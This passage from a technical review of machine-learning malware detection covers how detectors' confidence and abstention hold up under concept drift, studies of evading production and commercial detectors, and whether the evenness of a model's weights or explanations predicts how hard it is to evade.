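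Each detector trains on the 67,953 apps from 2021. Every month after that, it classifies the new apps, sends the ones it is least certain about to be labelled, and retrains with the new labels. The number labelled is fixed at 50, 100, 200 or 400 apps a month. Herzog and colleagues used the first half of 2022 for calibration and report results for the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024, averaged over five random seeds.

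The ten classifiers tested were Drebin, Sec-SVM, DeepDrebin, a random forest, and six other research systems called HCC, CADE, DRMD, RAMDA, TIF and MalCertain. Drebin and Sec-SVM use the score margin as their confidence, and most of the others use the probability they give to the predicted class. CADE has a second confidence function, the distance to the nearest group of training apps, and HCC has a second that compares an app with its 1,023 nearest labelled neighbours. Adding a method called Transcendent to Drebin and DeepDrebin gives four more, for a total of sixteen confidence functions.

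### Ranking ten predictions

Suppose a detector classifies ten apps and we rank its verdicts from most to least confident. The third and ninth are wrong. We can accept only the most confident verdict, or the top two, and so on down the list:

| Verdicts accepted | Last one added | Error rate among those accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Correct | 0% |
| 2 | Correct | 0% |
| 3 | Wrong | 33% |
| 4 | Correct | 25% |
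| 5 | Correct | 20% |
| 6 | Correct | 17% |
| 7 | Correct | 14% |
| 8 | Correct | 13% |
| 9 | Wrong | 22% |
| 10 | Correct | 20% |

The risk-coverage curve plots the error rate in the right-hand column against coverage, the share of verdicts accepted. The area under it is the average of the ten error rates, here 0.164. A perfect ranking would put both errors at the bottom, and its area would be 0.031. The excess area is the difference, 0.133, or 13.3 after multiplying by 100 as AURORA does. In general, if E_j is the number of errors among the j most confident of n verdicts,

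excess area = (1/n) Σ E_j/j − (the same average for a perfect ranking)

A lower excess area is better, and errors near the top of the ranking raise it the most. If the detector had been most confident about its first error, putting the errors in first and ninth place, the excess area would be 28.3. With errors in eighth and ninth place, it would be 2.4. The measure also depends on the number of errors, so Herzog and colleagues advise reading it together with the F1 score.

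Analysts can check only some of the apps, so AURORA also measures the share of a month's errors found among the apps that fit within the labelling budget. An analyst with time to check two of the ten apps would look at the ninth and tenth and find one of the two errors, or 50%. Two apps picked at random would contain 20% of the errors on average.

AURORA measures trends with the Theil–Sen slope, the median of the slopes between all pairs of months. If the F1 score is 50%, 48%, 20% and 44% in four successive months, the six slopes are −28, −15, −2, −2, −2 and +24 points a month, and their median is −2. A least-squares line would have a slope of −4.6 because of the one bad month. The same slope, calculated from monthly scores of the confidence ranking, shows whether the ranking is getting worse at separating wrong verdicts from right ones. Each monthly score is the chance that a wrong verdict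 has lower confidence than a right one, which is 0.5 for a useless ranking.

### The best detector did not have the best ranking

The table gives the results for a budget of 400 apps a month. The versions labeled "Credibility" use Transcendent, calibrated on either one or five splits of the training data.

| Detector and confidence function | F1 | Excess area (×100) | Errors within the budget | Change in F1 from abstaining | F1 trend, points a month |
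| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DRMD | 43.5% | 5.41 | 30.6% | +0.1 | −0.93 |
| RAMDA | 41.5% | 6.15 | 30.1% | −7.3 | −0.89 |
| HCC, probability | 39.1% | 5.36 | 27.4% | −13.3 | −1.04 |
| HCC, neighbours | 39.1% | 7.12 | 17.2% | +4.1 | −1.04 |
| DeepDrebin | 38.5% | 4.53 | 30.3% | −7.4 | −1.23 |
| DeepDrebin, credibility (five splits) | 38.4% | 4.70 | 26.7% | +7.0 | −1.33 |
| CADE, probability | 38.3% | 7.04 | 21.4% | −35.5 | −0.81 |
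| CADE, distance | 38.3% | 8.20 | 18.0% | +4.2 | −0.81 |
| TIF | 38.3% | 5.68 | 27.5% | −18.1 | −1.20 |
| Random forest | 37.8% | 4.99 | 29.6% | −13.0 | −0.82 |
| DeepDrebin, credibility (one split) | 37.7% | 4.87 | 25.3% | +6.4 | −1.23 |
| Drebin, credibility (five splits) | 32.2% | 5.17 | 27.2% | +6.1 | −1.33 |
| Drebin, credibility (one split) | 31.5% | 5.24 | 27.2% | +6.0 | −1.34 |
| Drebin | 30.4% | 5.18 | 29.7% | −7.3 | −1.32 |
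| MalCertain | 29.7% | 6.35 | 28.4% | −5.0 | −1.33 |
| Sec-SVM | 26.8% | 5.61 | 27.4% | −4.3 | −1.61 |

DRMD had the highest F1 score at all four budgets, but DeepDrebin, with or without credibility, always had the smallest excess area. DeepDrebin is a small, fairly old network, yet it ranked its errors better than CADE and HCC, which were designed to cope with drift.

More labels helped most detectors but did not solve the problem. DRMD's F1 score rose from 33.1% with 50 labels a month to 43.5% with 400, while MalCertain's stayed near 30%. The runs with 400 labels were separate from the others, so the differences between budgets are approximate.

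### Why abstaining lowered F1

A detector abstains when it is unsure about an app and leaves the verdict to an analyst. At the start of each month, Herzog and colleagues set the confidence threshold so that the detector would have abstained on an average of 400 apps a month over the previous six months. They then calculated the F1 score on the remaining apps. Abstaining lowered this score for nine of the sixteen confidence functions, and for ten at each of the smaller monthly budgets for abstentions.

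This is surprising, because the 400 apps each confidence function was least certain about contained more errors than 400 chosen at random would. F1 ignores benign apps that the detector correctly passes, so it can fall when abstention removes correct detections. Suppose 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious, and a detector catches 60 of them and raises 30 false alarms. Its F1 score is 63%. It then abstains on 50 apps: 30 correct detections, 10 false alarms and 10 missed malicious apps. The error rate among accepted apps falls from 7% to 5.3%, but F1 falls to 55% because half the correct detections are gone.

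Whether this matters depends on what happens to the rejected apps. If analysts classify all 50 correctly, the whole system's F1 score rises to 74%. A negative number in the table means that the accepted verdicts can't be trusted more just because the doubtful ones were removed. Because AURORA doesn't measure the result after review, the number doesn't show that abstaining would do harm where analysts check the rejected apps.

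The choice of confidence function can turn a loss into a gain even when the detector's verdicts are identical. HCC lost 13.3 points when it abstained based on probability and gained 4.1 when it abstained based on neighbours, although the neighbour comparison was worse at ranking errors. Part of the gain came from rejecting more of the incoming apps, 16.2% compared with 10.2%. When Herzog and colleagues set the threshold in mid-2022 and never changed it, HCC with neighbours gained 14.6 points, but it did so by rejecting 38% of all apps.

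### Conformal credibility

Abstaining helped Transcendent at every budget. *Transcending TRANSCEND* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method, which builds on conformal prediction, a statistical technique for judging how unusual a new example is compared with earlier ones. Transcendent sets aside some labelled apps for calibration. When the detector classifies a new app as malicious, Transcendent compares it only with the malicious calibration apps. The new app's credibility is the share of those apps that are at least as unusual as it is. With a detector like Drebin, "unusual" means close to the threshold or on the wrong side of it. If 10 of 200 malicious calibration apps are at least as unusual as the new one, its credibility is 5%.

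Comparing apps within a class probably explains the gains. Suppose two apps are equally close to the threshold, one flagged and one passed. A score margin treats them alike. But if 15% of malicious calibration apps lie that close and only 2% of benign ones do, the flagged app has a credibility of 15% and the passed app 2%. Transcendent would reject the passed app first. That app may well be missed malware, and rejecting it can't remove a correct detection.

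DeepDrebin with credibility from five splits had the highest F1 score on accepted apps, 45.4%. Rejecting more apps can't explain this score, because it rejected 11.4% of arrivals, just under the target of 11.7%. Credibility was better only at choosing which doubtful verdicts to withhold. It didn't rank errors better overall, since its excess area was slightly larger than plain DeepDrebin's and fewer errors fell within the budget.

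Barbero and colleagues had reported much larger gains. They trained Drebin on apps from 2014 and tested it on the next 48 months without retraining. With no rejection, its average F1 score was 44% to 48%, depending on the setup. The score was 76% to 95% on the apps that Transcendent kept, but 39% to 53% when apps were rejected by the detector's raw probabilities. They used labelled apps to choose the rejection thresholds that gave the highest F1 score with at most 15% rejected. AURORA used no labels for this step because an operator would have new labels only for the apps that analysts had checked, which are not a representative sample.

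Barbero and colleagues found an F1 score of zero on rejected apps in two of the three versions they tested. This means that the detector correctly flagged no malware among those apps, but it does not establish their conclusion that the detector would have misclassified every one. The rejected apps could still have included any number of benign apps that the detector classified correctly, which an analyst would have had to check unnecessarily.

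Conformal prediction's usual guarantee on its error rate assumes that new apps resemble the old ones. Drift breaks this assumption, so Transcendent uses low credibility as an alarm without guaranteeing a particular error rate. Jordaney, Wang and colleagues showed in *Misleading Metrics*, an early account of the approach, that the alarm can work without labels. Malware from 2014 had much lower credibility than the 2010 to 2012 malware used to train their model. Their example was easy, though, because the old and new apps came from two separate collections. Barbero and colleagues later found that joining these collections produces a much larger shift than apps from a single source show over time.

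### Confident mistakes

No confidence function in AURORA ranked more than a third of a month's errors among the 400 least certain apps. With a perfect ranking, a budget of 400 checks would have covered nearly all the errors in most months, because between 1,700 and 5,600 apps arrived each month and about 8% of verdicts were wrong.

The remaining errors were rated no less reliable than many correct verdicts, and some were rated more reliable. Of the 1% of verdicts with the highest DRMD confidence, 13% were wrong. For CADE's distance measure, the figure was 17%. CADE's errors were concentrated at distances typical of the training apps, although the method assumes that apps far from its training groups are riskier. A new malicious app with the same features as ordinary benign apps will fall close to the training apps on a measure like this, so the detector will pass it with high confidence.

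The score margin did somewhat better. The 400 apps with the smallest margins contained 29.7% of Drebin's errors, about two and a half times as many as 400 random apps would contain. Sending these apps to an analyst is therefore worthwhile, but about 70% of the errors would go unreviewed, so a large margin is only weak evidence that a verdict on a new app is right.

Converting margins into more accurate probabilities wouldn't help, because any conversion that keeps the order leaves the same apps at the bottom of the list. Probabilities can also be accurate on average without showing an analyst which verdicts to check. For example, a detector that is right 92% of the time could report 92% confidence in every verdict.

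One reviewer of an earlier version pointed out that finding errors and choosing apps for retraining are different tasks. Retraining on a correctly classified app may improve the detector a lot, while retraining on twenty misclassified copies of the same program may help little more than retraining on one. AURORA's figures therefore measure how well the detector's confidence helps find errors, but not how well it helps choose apps for retraining.

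### Decline despite monthly retraining

Every detector got worse on Hypercube, at every labelling budget and with every random seed. With 400 labels a month, the slowest decline was 0.81 points of F1 a month, or more than 20 points over the test. Sec-SVM lost twice as much. The confidence rankings also got worse for 13 of the 16 functions. At the start, HCC's neighbour comparison had a 62% chance of giving a wrong verdict lower confidence than a right one. By the end, this had fallen to 48%, slightly worse than chance. Transcendent didn't slow the decline in F1, and its rankings deteriorated faster than those of the detectors it was applied to.

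Herzog and colleagues also tested five of the methods on three older Android collections, where the decline was much less widespread. F1 scores barely moved on one, mostly rose on another, and fell by at most 0.55 points a month on the third. DeepDrebin, with or without credibility, led on both F1 and excess area on two of the collections. The time spans and training procedures differ from those of the main test, so it isn't clear whether newer malware, stricter selection of apps or something else makes Hypercube harder. Hypercube's more careful design is a reason to give its results more weight, but a steady decline despite retraining has so far been shown on only that dataset.

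A stable F1 score doesn't guarantee a stable ranking either. On one of the older collections, with 50 labels a month, DeepDrebin's F1 score rose by 1.8 points a month while its ranking fell from 0.76 to 0.46, at which point its confidence was useless for finding errors.

### Natural change and targeted attacks

AURORA covers only natural change, in which malware and benign apps evolve but nobody modifies an app to evade a particular detector. The reviewers asked for tests with adversarial malware, and Herzog and colleagues list this among the requests they did not address. An attacker who knows that analysts check doubtful verdicts has a reason to keep changing an app until the detector labels it benign with high confidence, so the share of errors within the budget could be much lower under attack. Good results over time would not show that a detector resists evasion, since McFadden and colleagues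 found that monthly retraining kept detectors more accurate but left them almost as easy to evade.

Another reviewer objected that adding so many metrics "does not make things clearer" for someone who has to choose a detector. Herzog and colleagues responded by cutting several measures that nearly duplicated others. The remaining measures often rank the detectors differently. For example, the share of errors within the budget and the effect of abstaining give quite different rankings, so merging them would hide a real choice.

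They advise starting with the failure that would do the most harm. A team with a fixed number of analysts should first check whether the number of rejected apps stays near its target. With CADE's probabilities, that number averaged about twice the target. The F1 score on accepted apps matters more if the organisation acts automatically on accepted verdicts, and the trends matter more if it rarely retrains the detector. A buyer who knows how the detector will be used can follow this advice, but the reviewer's complaint still holds for anyone who wants to know which of the sixteen is best.

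## Tests of detectors in use

Nearly all the detectors in the earlier tests were research models attacked in isolation. A detector in use is usually one part of a larger system with hand-written rules, several models and cloud services, and outsiders seldom know which part produced a verdict. Tests of such systems better reflect what an attacker faces, but researchers control much less of the experiment.

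### The file-type model in Gmail

Gmail scans attachments for malware in three steps. Signatures catch known malware, a second step identifies the file's type, and a scanner specialised in that type (PDF documents, for example) then examines the file. Gmail selects scanners by file type because running every scanner on every attachment would be too slow and expensive. The second step uses Magika, among other tools. Magika is a neural network that assigns a file to one of 113 types, reading only 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end. It doesn't look for malware, but if it mistakes a malicious PDF for another type, the PDF scanner may never examine the file.

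*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) measured how easily an attacker could make Magika misclassify a file. A white-box attack was realistic because Google had published Magika's weights and Gmail was using the same ones. In a test on 1,130 files, ten of each type, changing five bytes made Magika misclassify 90% of them, though some of those changes would have broken the files. A second test, on seven common formats, allowed changes only to bytes that don't affect how the file works. The attack then needed 13 bytes to reach 90%, and it always succeeded when there was no limit on the number of bytes it could change.

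The 90% is the share of files that Magika misclassified, not the share of malware that would get through Gmail. Nasr and colleagues demonstrated one attack on the whole system, with Gmail's permission, in which a modified malicious PDF reached a second account of their own. They had picked a PDF that popular antivirus scanners already missed. They also had to remove its filename extension and get it past an older type checker, because Gmail appeared to send files ending in ".pdf" to the PDF scanner however Magika classified them. One delivery shows that the route existed, but it isn't enough to estimate a success rate. A file without an extension is also less likely to be opened, although this one opened normally on a Linux computer.

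Nasr and colleagues then looked for a defence that would work if Google kept the deployed model secret. They tested each candidate with transfer attacks, in which an attacker who knows Magika's design and training code trains substitute models on similar data and searches for changes that fool all the substitutes at once. The simplest defence was to retrain Magika from a new random start. Ten-byte changes prepared on a single substitute then succeeded 35% of the time, but the rate rose as the attacker trained more substitutes. Reading bytes from secret positions in the file also failed, because attacks using enough substitutes (the tests used up to 4,096) succeeded more than 90% of the time. Adversarial training against ten-byte changes lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and larger changes still succeeded almost every time.

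The chosen defence uses a secret key to scramble the 1,536 bytes before the network reads them. It applies a single round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally takes ten or more. One round left enough of a pattern for the network to recognise file types, while more rounds made it much less accurate. An attacker with 512 substitute models, each trained with a different key, succeeded only 20% of the time when changing 50 bytes. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, and Google has deployed the defence in Gmail.

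The improvement from "13 bytes for 90%" to "50 bytes for 20%" comes partly from secrecy, because the attacker had the deployed weights in the first test but had to guess at them in the second. Attackers can also change more than 50 bytes, since most common formats have room for more than 1,000 freely chosen bytes near the start of the file. Nasr and colleagues found that even random changes can defeat the defended model if there are enough of them. The defence removes most of the advantage that the published model gave attackers, as intended, but it doesn't make file-type detection robust in general.

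### One component and the whole system

If a system flags a file whenever any of its parts does, an attacker has to evade all of them. Suppose 90% of modified files evade a model and a separate set of rules catches 60% of those, so 36% evade the whole system. The 60% has to be measured on files that evaded the model, because the model and the rules may fail on the same files. Multiplying evasion rates from separate tests would miss this overlap.

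The antivirus company Kaspersky attacked a neural network similar to the one in its own product. It had trained the network on about 300 million files and set the threshold to give one false positive per 100,000 benign files, a thousandth of the 1% rate common in research. At that threshold the network detected about 60% of malware. A white-box attack, which altered the features as if new sections had been added to each file, removed 89% of those detections. Under attack, the network would thus miss about 93% of malware (1 − 0.60 × 0.11).

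Keeping the network on the company's servers would not have helped much. Kaspersky also trained substitutes on new files labelled with the product's verdicts, and attacks prepared on these substitutes worked about as well, though they took more steps. But the product also uses behaviour analysis, detection rules and human analysts, which already catch much of the 40% of unmodified malware that the network misses. Kaspersky therefore argues that fooling the network will not by itself get malware past the product. This is plausible, but attacking only the network doesn't test how much the other layers would catch.

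The dispute in the best-known public case was also about how much a product relies on one model. In July 2019 the security firm Skylight disclosed a way to evade CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product built around a neural network. According to CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), simple changes to most known malicious files would probably make the product mistake them for benign ones. Skylight called this a universal bypass, but BlackBerry Cylance (2019) replied that it was not universal and affected one component. In TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, Skylight's Ashkenazy said the method's wider effect depended on how much weight a product gave its AI model.

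Panettieri's *BlackBerry Cylance Addresses Security Issue* lists three changes the company made. It added checks for manipulated features, altered the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. The repairs are sensible, but none of these accounts gives an evasion rate for the repaired product.

### A Windows detector with three levels

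Companies rarely reveal how the parts of their malware detectors fit together, so *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* introduces OBELISK, a detector modeled on what is known of commercial designs. The first level has 236 signatures and a list of known Windows files. The second is a set of decision trees on EMBER features. The third, Nebula, is a neural network whose input is a record of what the program does in an emulator, software that imitates a Windows computer.

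Extracting EMBER features takes about 0.26 seconds per file and emulation about 8 seconds, so the average time per file depends mainly on how many files reach the emulator at the third level. In the standard version, the trees can flag a file but can't pass it as benign, so nearly every benign program goes to the emulator and the average file takes more than four seconds. The other versions have two cut-offs. At the widest setting, a file that scores below 0.037 passes as benign, one above 0.963 is flagged, and only those in between go to the emulator. This makes most of these versions about ten times faster.

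The study compared 37 configurations: the standard one and three variants, each with twelve cut-off settings. In one variant, each level trains only on files that the earlier levels left undecided. At the widest setting, this cut Nebula's training set from 67,611 emulation reports to 3,373. The resulting detector took the least time to train and still caught about 96% of unmodified malware at a false-positive rate of about 1%. Configurations that needed reports for all the training files took over 100 hours to prepare.

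The low-compute detector did much worse under attack than the standard version, which was the most robust in almost every case. The researchers modified 700 malicious files by adding content, and counted a file as evading a configuration if any of the attacks in a set succeeded on it. Depending on the test, the attacker knew nothing about the system, or knew the signatures, the trees, or both. With wide cut-offs, a file that gets a low enough score from the trees never reaches the emulator, so the attacker only has to get past the first two levels. In the lowest-compute version, Nebula stopped almost none of the modified files that did reach the emulator, because it had trained on so few reports. Narrower cut-offs reduced the problem. The best low-compute configuration detected fewer modified files than the standard version, but the average difference was less than 10%.

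In the standard version, signatures stopped about 75% of attacks when the attacker didn't know them and about 25% when the attacker did. The informed attacker didn't remove anything from the malware that matched a signature, and only avoided adding content that would match one. Most of the protection therefore probably came from signatures that happened to match the added content rather than the original malware, and an attacker could avoid those matches by adding different content.

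Attacks can also do damage without evading detection. Added content slows feature extraction, and files that get past the trees' upper cut-off trigger emulation, so a flood of modified files could overload the system.

The robustness results are probably optimistic. The researchers attacked only the first two levels because they found no stable public tool for attacking the third, behaviour analysis. They also didn't attack the complete system with repeated queries, which would have taken too long. The accuracy results exclude files that the emulator couldn't process, although a product has to give some verdict on them. The emulator failed on about 22% of the training files. About half of the benign test files were collected in 2024, two years after the malware, and a similar mismatch distorted Drebin's scores.

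### An early comparison with commercial products

Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge*, compared four commercial antivirus products with two learned models, MalConv and a model that counts short byte sequences (n-grams). They used about 80,000 files, half of them malicious. In one test they made up to ten random changes, such as renaming a section or adding an unused import, to each of 1,000 malicious files, and stopped if the file evaded detection. In another they packed all the files. Packing compresses a program and hides its code until it runs.

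| Detector | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Evaded after random changes, of 1,000 | Detection rate, packed | False-positive rate, packed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N-gram model | 98.7% | 7.9% | 3 | 95.0% | 25.2% |
| MalConv | 97.2% | 9.3% | 20 | 92.2% | 31.9% |
| AV1 | 99.5% | 5.7% | 783 | 60.8% | 3.0% |
| AV2 | 64.9% | 0.6% | more than 215 | 56.5% | 0.7% |
| AV3 | 80.5% | 1.5% | 130 | 57.6% | 0.9% |
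| AV4 | 91.9% | 6.2% | 215 | 95.2% | 6.6% |

Fleshman and colleagues concluded that the learned models were more robust to this kind of modification. That holds for random changes, which are a weak attack. When Li and colleagues ran MalGuise, the attack from *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, it evaded MalConv for more than 90% of files. High false-positive rates also made the learned models harder to evade, but they can't fully explain the models' robustness, because AV1 did worst of all with a rate that was not much lower.

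The malware's age probably contributed to the drop in detection. The companies had had time to write signatures for these files, and a signature that matches one exact file fails when that file changes. AV1's results fit this pattern, since it detected nearly all the files before the changes and missed most of them afterwards. On new malware, it would have had fewer such signatures to lose, so its detection rate would have started lower and might have fallen less.

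The packing test shows why attack tests should include benign files. The learned models still detected over 92% of packed malware, but they also flagged a quarter to a third of packed benign programs, so the detection rate alone overstates their robustness. Most packed files in their training data were malicious, so the models had partly learned to treat packing itself as a sign of malware.

The commercial product AV4 did best in a further test, in which Fleshman and colleagues hid malicious code in 13,560 benign programs by reusing instructions that the programs already contained. AV4 flagged 22 percentage points more of the programs after the change, while no other detector gained more than about one point. An n-gram model trained to recognise this technique did so with 97.6% accuracy, so the learned models had missed it because they lacked examples. A company that knows about a new technique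 can write a rule for it before enough examples exist to train on.

### Leading products on VirusTotal

Later studies mostly used VirusTotal. In *Measuring Vulnerabilities of Malware Detectors with Explainability-Guided Evasion Attacks*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021) modified Android malware by adding up to 75 features that had misled a research model. Of 60 products, an average of 33.69 flagged the original apps and 23.31 flagged the modified ones, a drop of about 10 products, or 31%. The paper states that the attack bypassed 36.69 products on average, but this includes about 26 that had not flagged the original apps. The same attack lowered the research model's detection rate from 97% to 14%.

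Individual products varied widely around the average. Sun and colleagues looked separately at the 50 products that had detected at least half of the originals. Five were unaffected, while the detection rates of several others fell by 60 percentage points or more.

Kozák and Jureček tested only the ten best products in a 2022 ranking, two of which gave identical verdicts. They submitted modified versions of 2,000 malicious Windows programs to each product. The attack tools had prepared the files against EMBER and MalConv, so these were transfer attacks on the products. The most successful single tool, AMG, chose its changes at random. Its evasion rate ranged from 2% against the most resistant product to 34% against the least, with an average of about 12%. A version of AMG that had learned to evade EMBER averaged only about 2.5%. Much of what it had learned was evidently specific to EMBER.

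Kozák and Jureček then used a second tool to modify every file that a product still detected. The best pair of tools raised the average evasion rate to 15.9%, and the rate against the weakest product to 44.8%. They didn't check that the files still worked, and two rounds of changes give a program more chances to break, so the rate for working malware could be lower.

Other attacks could succeed more often than these figures show. Another tool, MalwareTotal, reportedly evaded two commercial products with 92.6% and 98.5% of files, compared with 17.3% and 14.9% for the GAMMA attack. Testing with GAMMA alone would have made both products look strong.

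### The 2026 dataset of modified malware

*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) applied five attack tools, including MalwareTotal, to about 79,000 malicious Windows programs in two collections, one sorted by malware family and the other by type, such as spyware. The main target was the standard research model, a set of decision trees trained on EMBER's 2018 data. After the attacks, 98.35% of the files it had flagged in the first collection evaded it, as did 92.20% in the second. However, it had flagged only 42.1% and 73.4% of the original files, respectively, so it was a weak detector for this malware even before the attacks.

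Most of ten leading antivirus products on VirusTotal resisted the same files much better than EMBER did, although some of the ten, and many lesser-known products, were easy to evade. The comparison favors the products because, when several tools produced a version of the same file, Košťál and Jureček generally kept the one that had the lowest EMBER score and so was most likely to fool it. The tools that hadn't been aimed at EMBER did better against the products. A fairer test would choose the most evasive version of each file separately for each detector.

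The research model's age may explain part of the difference. The newer EMBER2024 model detected 97.6% of the original files in the family collection, and the tools that targeted it rarely succeeded. The leading products may resist evasion for the same reason, without any special protection against it.

Košťál and Jureček also left out functional tests. One tool they used, Pesidious, produced the same output for different input files in 2,475 cases and returned the input unchanged in 502. They found these errors and removed the files, but a program that no longer runs would be harder to notice without such tests. Modification can also make malware easier to detect. In the family collection, it made EMBER flag 3,001 files that it had previously missed.

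A further test trained new models on the family collection to measure what happens when one detector's mistakes become another's training data. When modified malware wrongly labelled as benign made up 0.5% of the training files, the evasion rate rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. The F1 score on unmodified files stayed at 99.6%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the damage. Training on correctly labelled modified files made the model harder to evade. A company that takes its training labels from other detectors therefore needs to test each new version on modified malware as well.

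### What outsiders cannot see or control

Fleshman and colleagues' licences barred them from naming the products in a comparison, and similar restrictions kept them from using VirusTotal. Kozák and Jureček withheld product names to prevent misuse, while Košťál and Jureček did so because they didn't intend to rank companies. As a result, a buyer can't tell which product had the 2% evasion rate and which had the 34% rate, and nobody can track a product across studies.

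Products also change often. The CERT Coordination Center lists Cylance versions before 21 July 2019 as vulnerable. That date was three days after the disclosure, so an evasion rate measured that week would have been out of date by the next. Researchers can seldom repeat a test on an earlier version. Fleshman and colleagues wanted to test products on malware newer than the products but could not get old versions. A product test should at least give the date and version, and scan the original and modified files on the same day. Otherwise an update between the two scans could look like an effect of the attack.

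A product on VirusTotal may behave differently from the one on a customer's computer. Companies can choose different settings for it, and it may lack cloud-based analysis of a program's behaviour. A file that evades the VirusTotal version might therefore be caught when somebody tries to run it. Testing an installed copy doesn't entirely avoid this problem, because researchers may have to turn off its cloud features, as Fleshman and colleagues did to keep their private files from being uploaded. Some products on VirusTotal also don't always respond, so Sun and colleagues used only 60 of more than 70.

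The false-positive rate is usually unknown. Of the commercial tests described here, only the one by Fleshman and colleagues included benign files. In the others, a product that flagged every unusual-looking program would have appeared robust. Researchers could check for this by modifying benign programs in the same way and submitting them too. If a product flags many of them, it is probably reacting to the modification itself, and its customers would see false alarms on legitimate software that is packed or oddly built.

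## Which properties predict that a detector will hold up

Attack tests require a lot of computation. Melis and colleagues note that a security evaluation curve for one nonlinear detector can take hundreds of thousands of optimisation steps, and EXE-Bench directly attacked only six of its 30 detectors to save computing time. Developers would therefore like a property they can calculate from the detector itself to predict how well it resists evasion.

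An indicator of robustness could show which of several detectors is hardest to evade, or which files a single detector is most likely to miss after small changes to them. Most published evidence is about files, but someone choosing a detector needs to compare detectors.

### Evenly spread weights

In a linear detector, the largest weight limits how much one change can lower the score. If the weights are scaled so that their absolute values add up to 1, one change can lower the score by at most 1 when a single feature carries all the weight, and by at most 1/d when d features share it equally.

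Demontis and colleagues based Sec-SVM on this argument. It trains in the same way as Drebin's standard model, a support vector machine (SVM), but with a lower and an upper limit on every weight:

minimise ½ Σ w_k² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y_i f(x_i)), with w_lower ≤ w_k ≤ w_upper

Here y_i is +1 for malware and −1 for benign apps. The second sum penalises apps that fall on the wrong side of the threshold or too close to it, and C sets the strength of the penalty.

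The limits cut the largest weight to a fifth of what it was in Drebin, but evasion took seven and a half times as many changes. The size of the largest weight therefore predicted which model would be harder to evade, but not how much harder. One reason may be that the limits were tighter for harmless-looking features than for suspicious ones. Attackers then gain more by removing suspicious features than by adding harmless ones, and removing features can easily break an app.

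Demontis and colleagues still ran simulated attacks to choose the limits on Sec-SVM's weights, so the aim of evenly distributed weights guided the design but did not replace attack testing. Sec-SVM also resisted attacks better than Drebin in the 2025 competition that Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues describe, but it coped worse with concept drift in tests by Herzog and colleagues.

### Evenness of explanations

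A nonlinear model has no fixed weight for each feature. Melis and colleagues instead used explanation methods, which estimate how much each feature contributed to the verdict on a particular app. They compared three:

- The plain gradient is the rate at which the score changes with each feature, r_i = ∂f/∂x_i.
- Gradient*Input multiplies this by x_i, so only features that the app has count.
- Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from an empty app (all zeros) to the real one, and then multiplies by x_i.

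For a linear detector, the last two both give w_i x_i.

They then measured how evenly the contributions are spread. If F(k) is the share of the total that comes from the k largest of m contributions, all in absolute size, the two evenness measures are

E₁ = 2/(m − 1) · (m − Σ F(k))

E₂ = Σ |r_i| / (m · max |r_i|)

For contributions of 4, 2, 1 and 1, the values of F are 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 1, which add up to 3.125. E₁ is therefore ⅔ × (4 − 3.125) ≈ 0.58, and E₂ is 8/(4 × 4) = 0.5. Four equal contributions would give 1 on both measures.

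One proposed measure of robustness is the average of e^(−ℓ) over all attack budgets, where ℓ is the detector's loss on an app after the attack. A malicious app contributes 1 if the detector still flags it with no loss, and almost 0 if the detector confidently passes it. The average resembles the area under a security evaluation curve, except that it also depends on how far each score lies from the threshold.

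The experiment covered five classifiers with Drebin's features: the standard SVM, Sec-SVM, logistic regression, ridge regression and a nonlinear SVM called SVM-RBF. They trained each one on apps from 2010 to 2012 and again on apps from 2014 to 2016. A white-box attack then added features to malicious apps. The table gives the correlation between E₁ and robustness across the apps, using Integrated Gradients:

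| Classifier | Apps from 2010–2012 | Apps from 2014–2016 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SVM-RBF | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Sec-SVM | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Logistic regression | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Standard SVM | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Ridge regression | 0.47 | 0.18 |

With Gradient*Input, the correlation for SVM-RBF on the older apps was 0.80. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, which is 64% for SVM-RBF but only 3% for ridge regression, whose correlation was 0.18. With E₂, ridge regression's correlation on the newer apps was 0.10.

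Melis and colleagues state that the results on the newer apps were significant at p < 0.01 "in all cases", but their table lists most of the ridge regression results, and one for the standard SVM, only as p < 0.1. Even p < 0.1 looks too low for the weakest results. The other p-values in the table fit a sample of about 100 apps, and at that size a correlation of 0.10 has a p-value of about 0.3.

The plain gradient gave a correlation of −0.78 for SVM-RBF on the newer apps, meaning that apps with more even explanations were easier to evade, but 0.04 on the older apps. For the four linear classifiers the correlation is undefined, because the gradient is the same for every app. Melis and colleagues conclude that the plain gradient is unreliable and recommend the other two methods. This is reasonable, but a developer would need to know which method works before running any attacks, and these results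 suggest that the wrong choice can reverse the prediction.

Gradient*Input and Integrated Gradients also count only features that the app already has, so they leave out the ones that matter most to this attacker, who adds features that the app lacks. Suppose a linear detector flags scores of 0 or more, and an app has ten features with weights of 0.2 each, for a score of 2. The explanation is even, but if the app lacks a feature with a weight of −3, adding it lowers the score to −1 and evades the detector. Evenness is a useful indicator only if a model that spreads its suspicious weights also tends to spread its harmless ones. Sec-SVM spreads both by design, but other models may not.

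An indicator also adds little for linear detectors, since one can calculate the evasion distance exactly from the weights. The method would be most useful for nonlinear detectors, but the study included only one, SVM-RBF.

### Comparing files and comparing detectors

Each correlation in the table was computed within a single detector. The correlations show that apps with more even explanations usually had a harder time evading detection, but not that a detector with more even explanations is harder to evade. For example, detector A might have three apps with evenness 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and evasion distances of 10, 15 and 20, while detector B has three apps with evenness 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and distances of 2, 4 and 6. The correlation is perfect within each detector, yet B has more even explanations and is much easier to evade.

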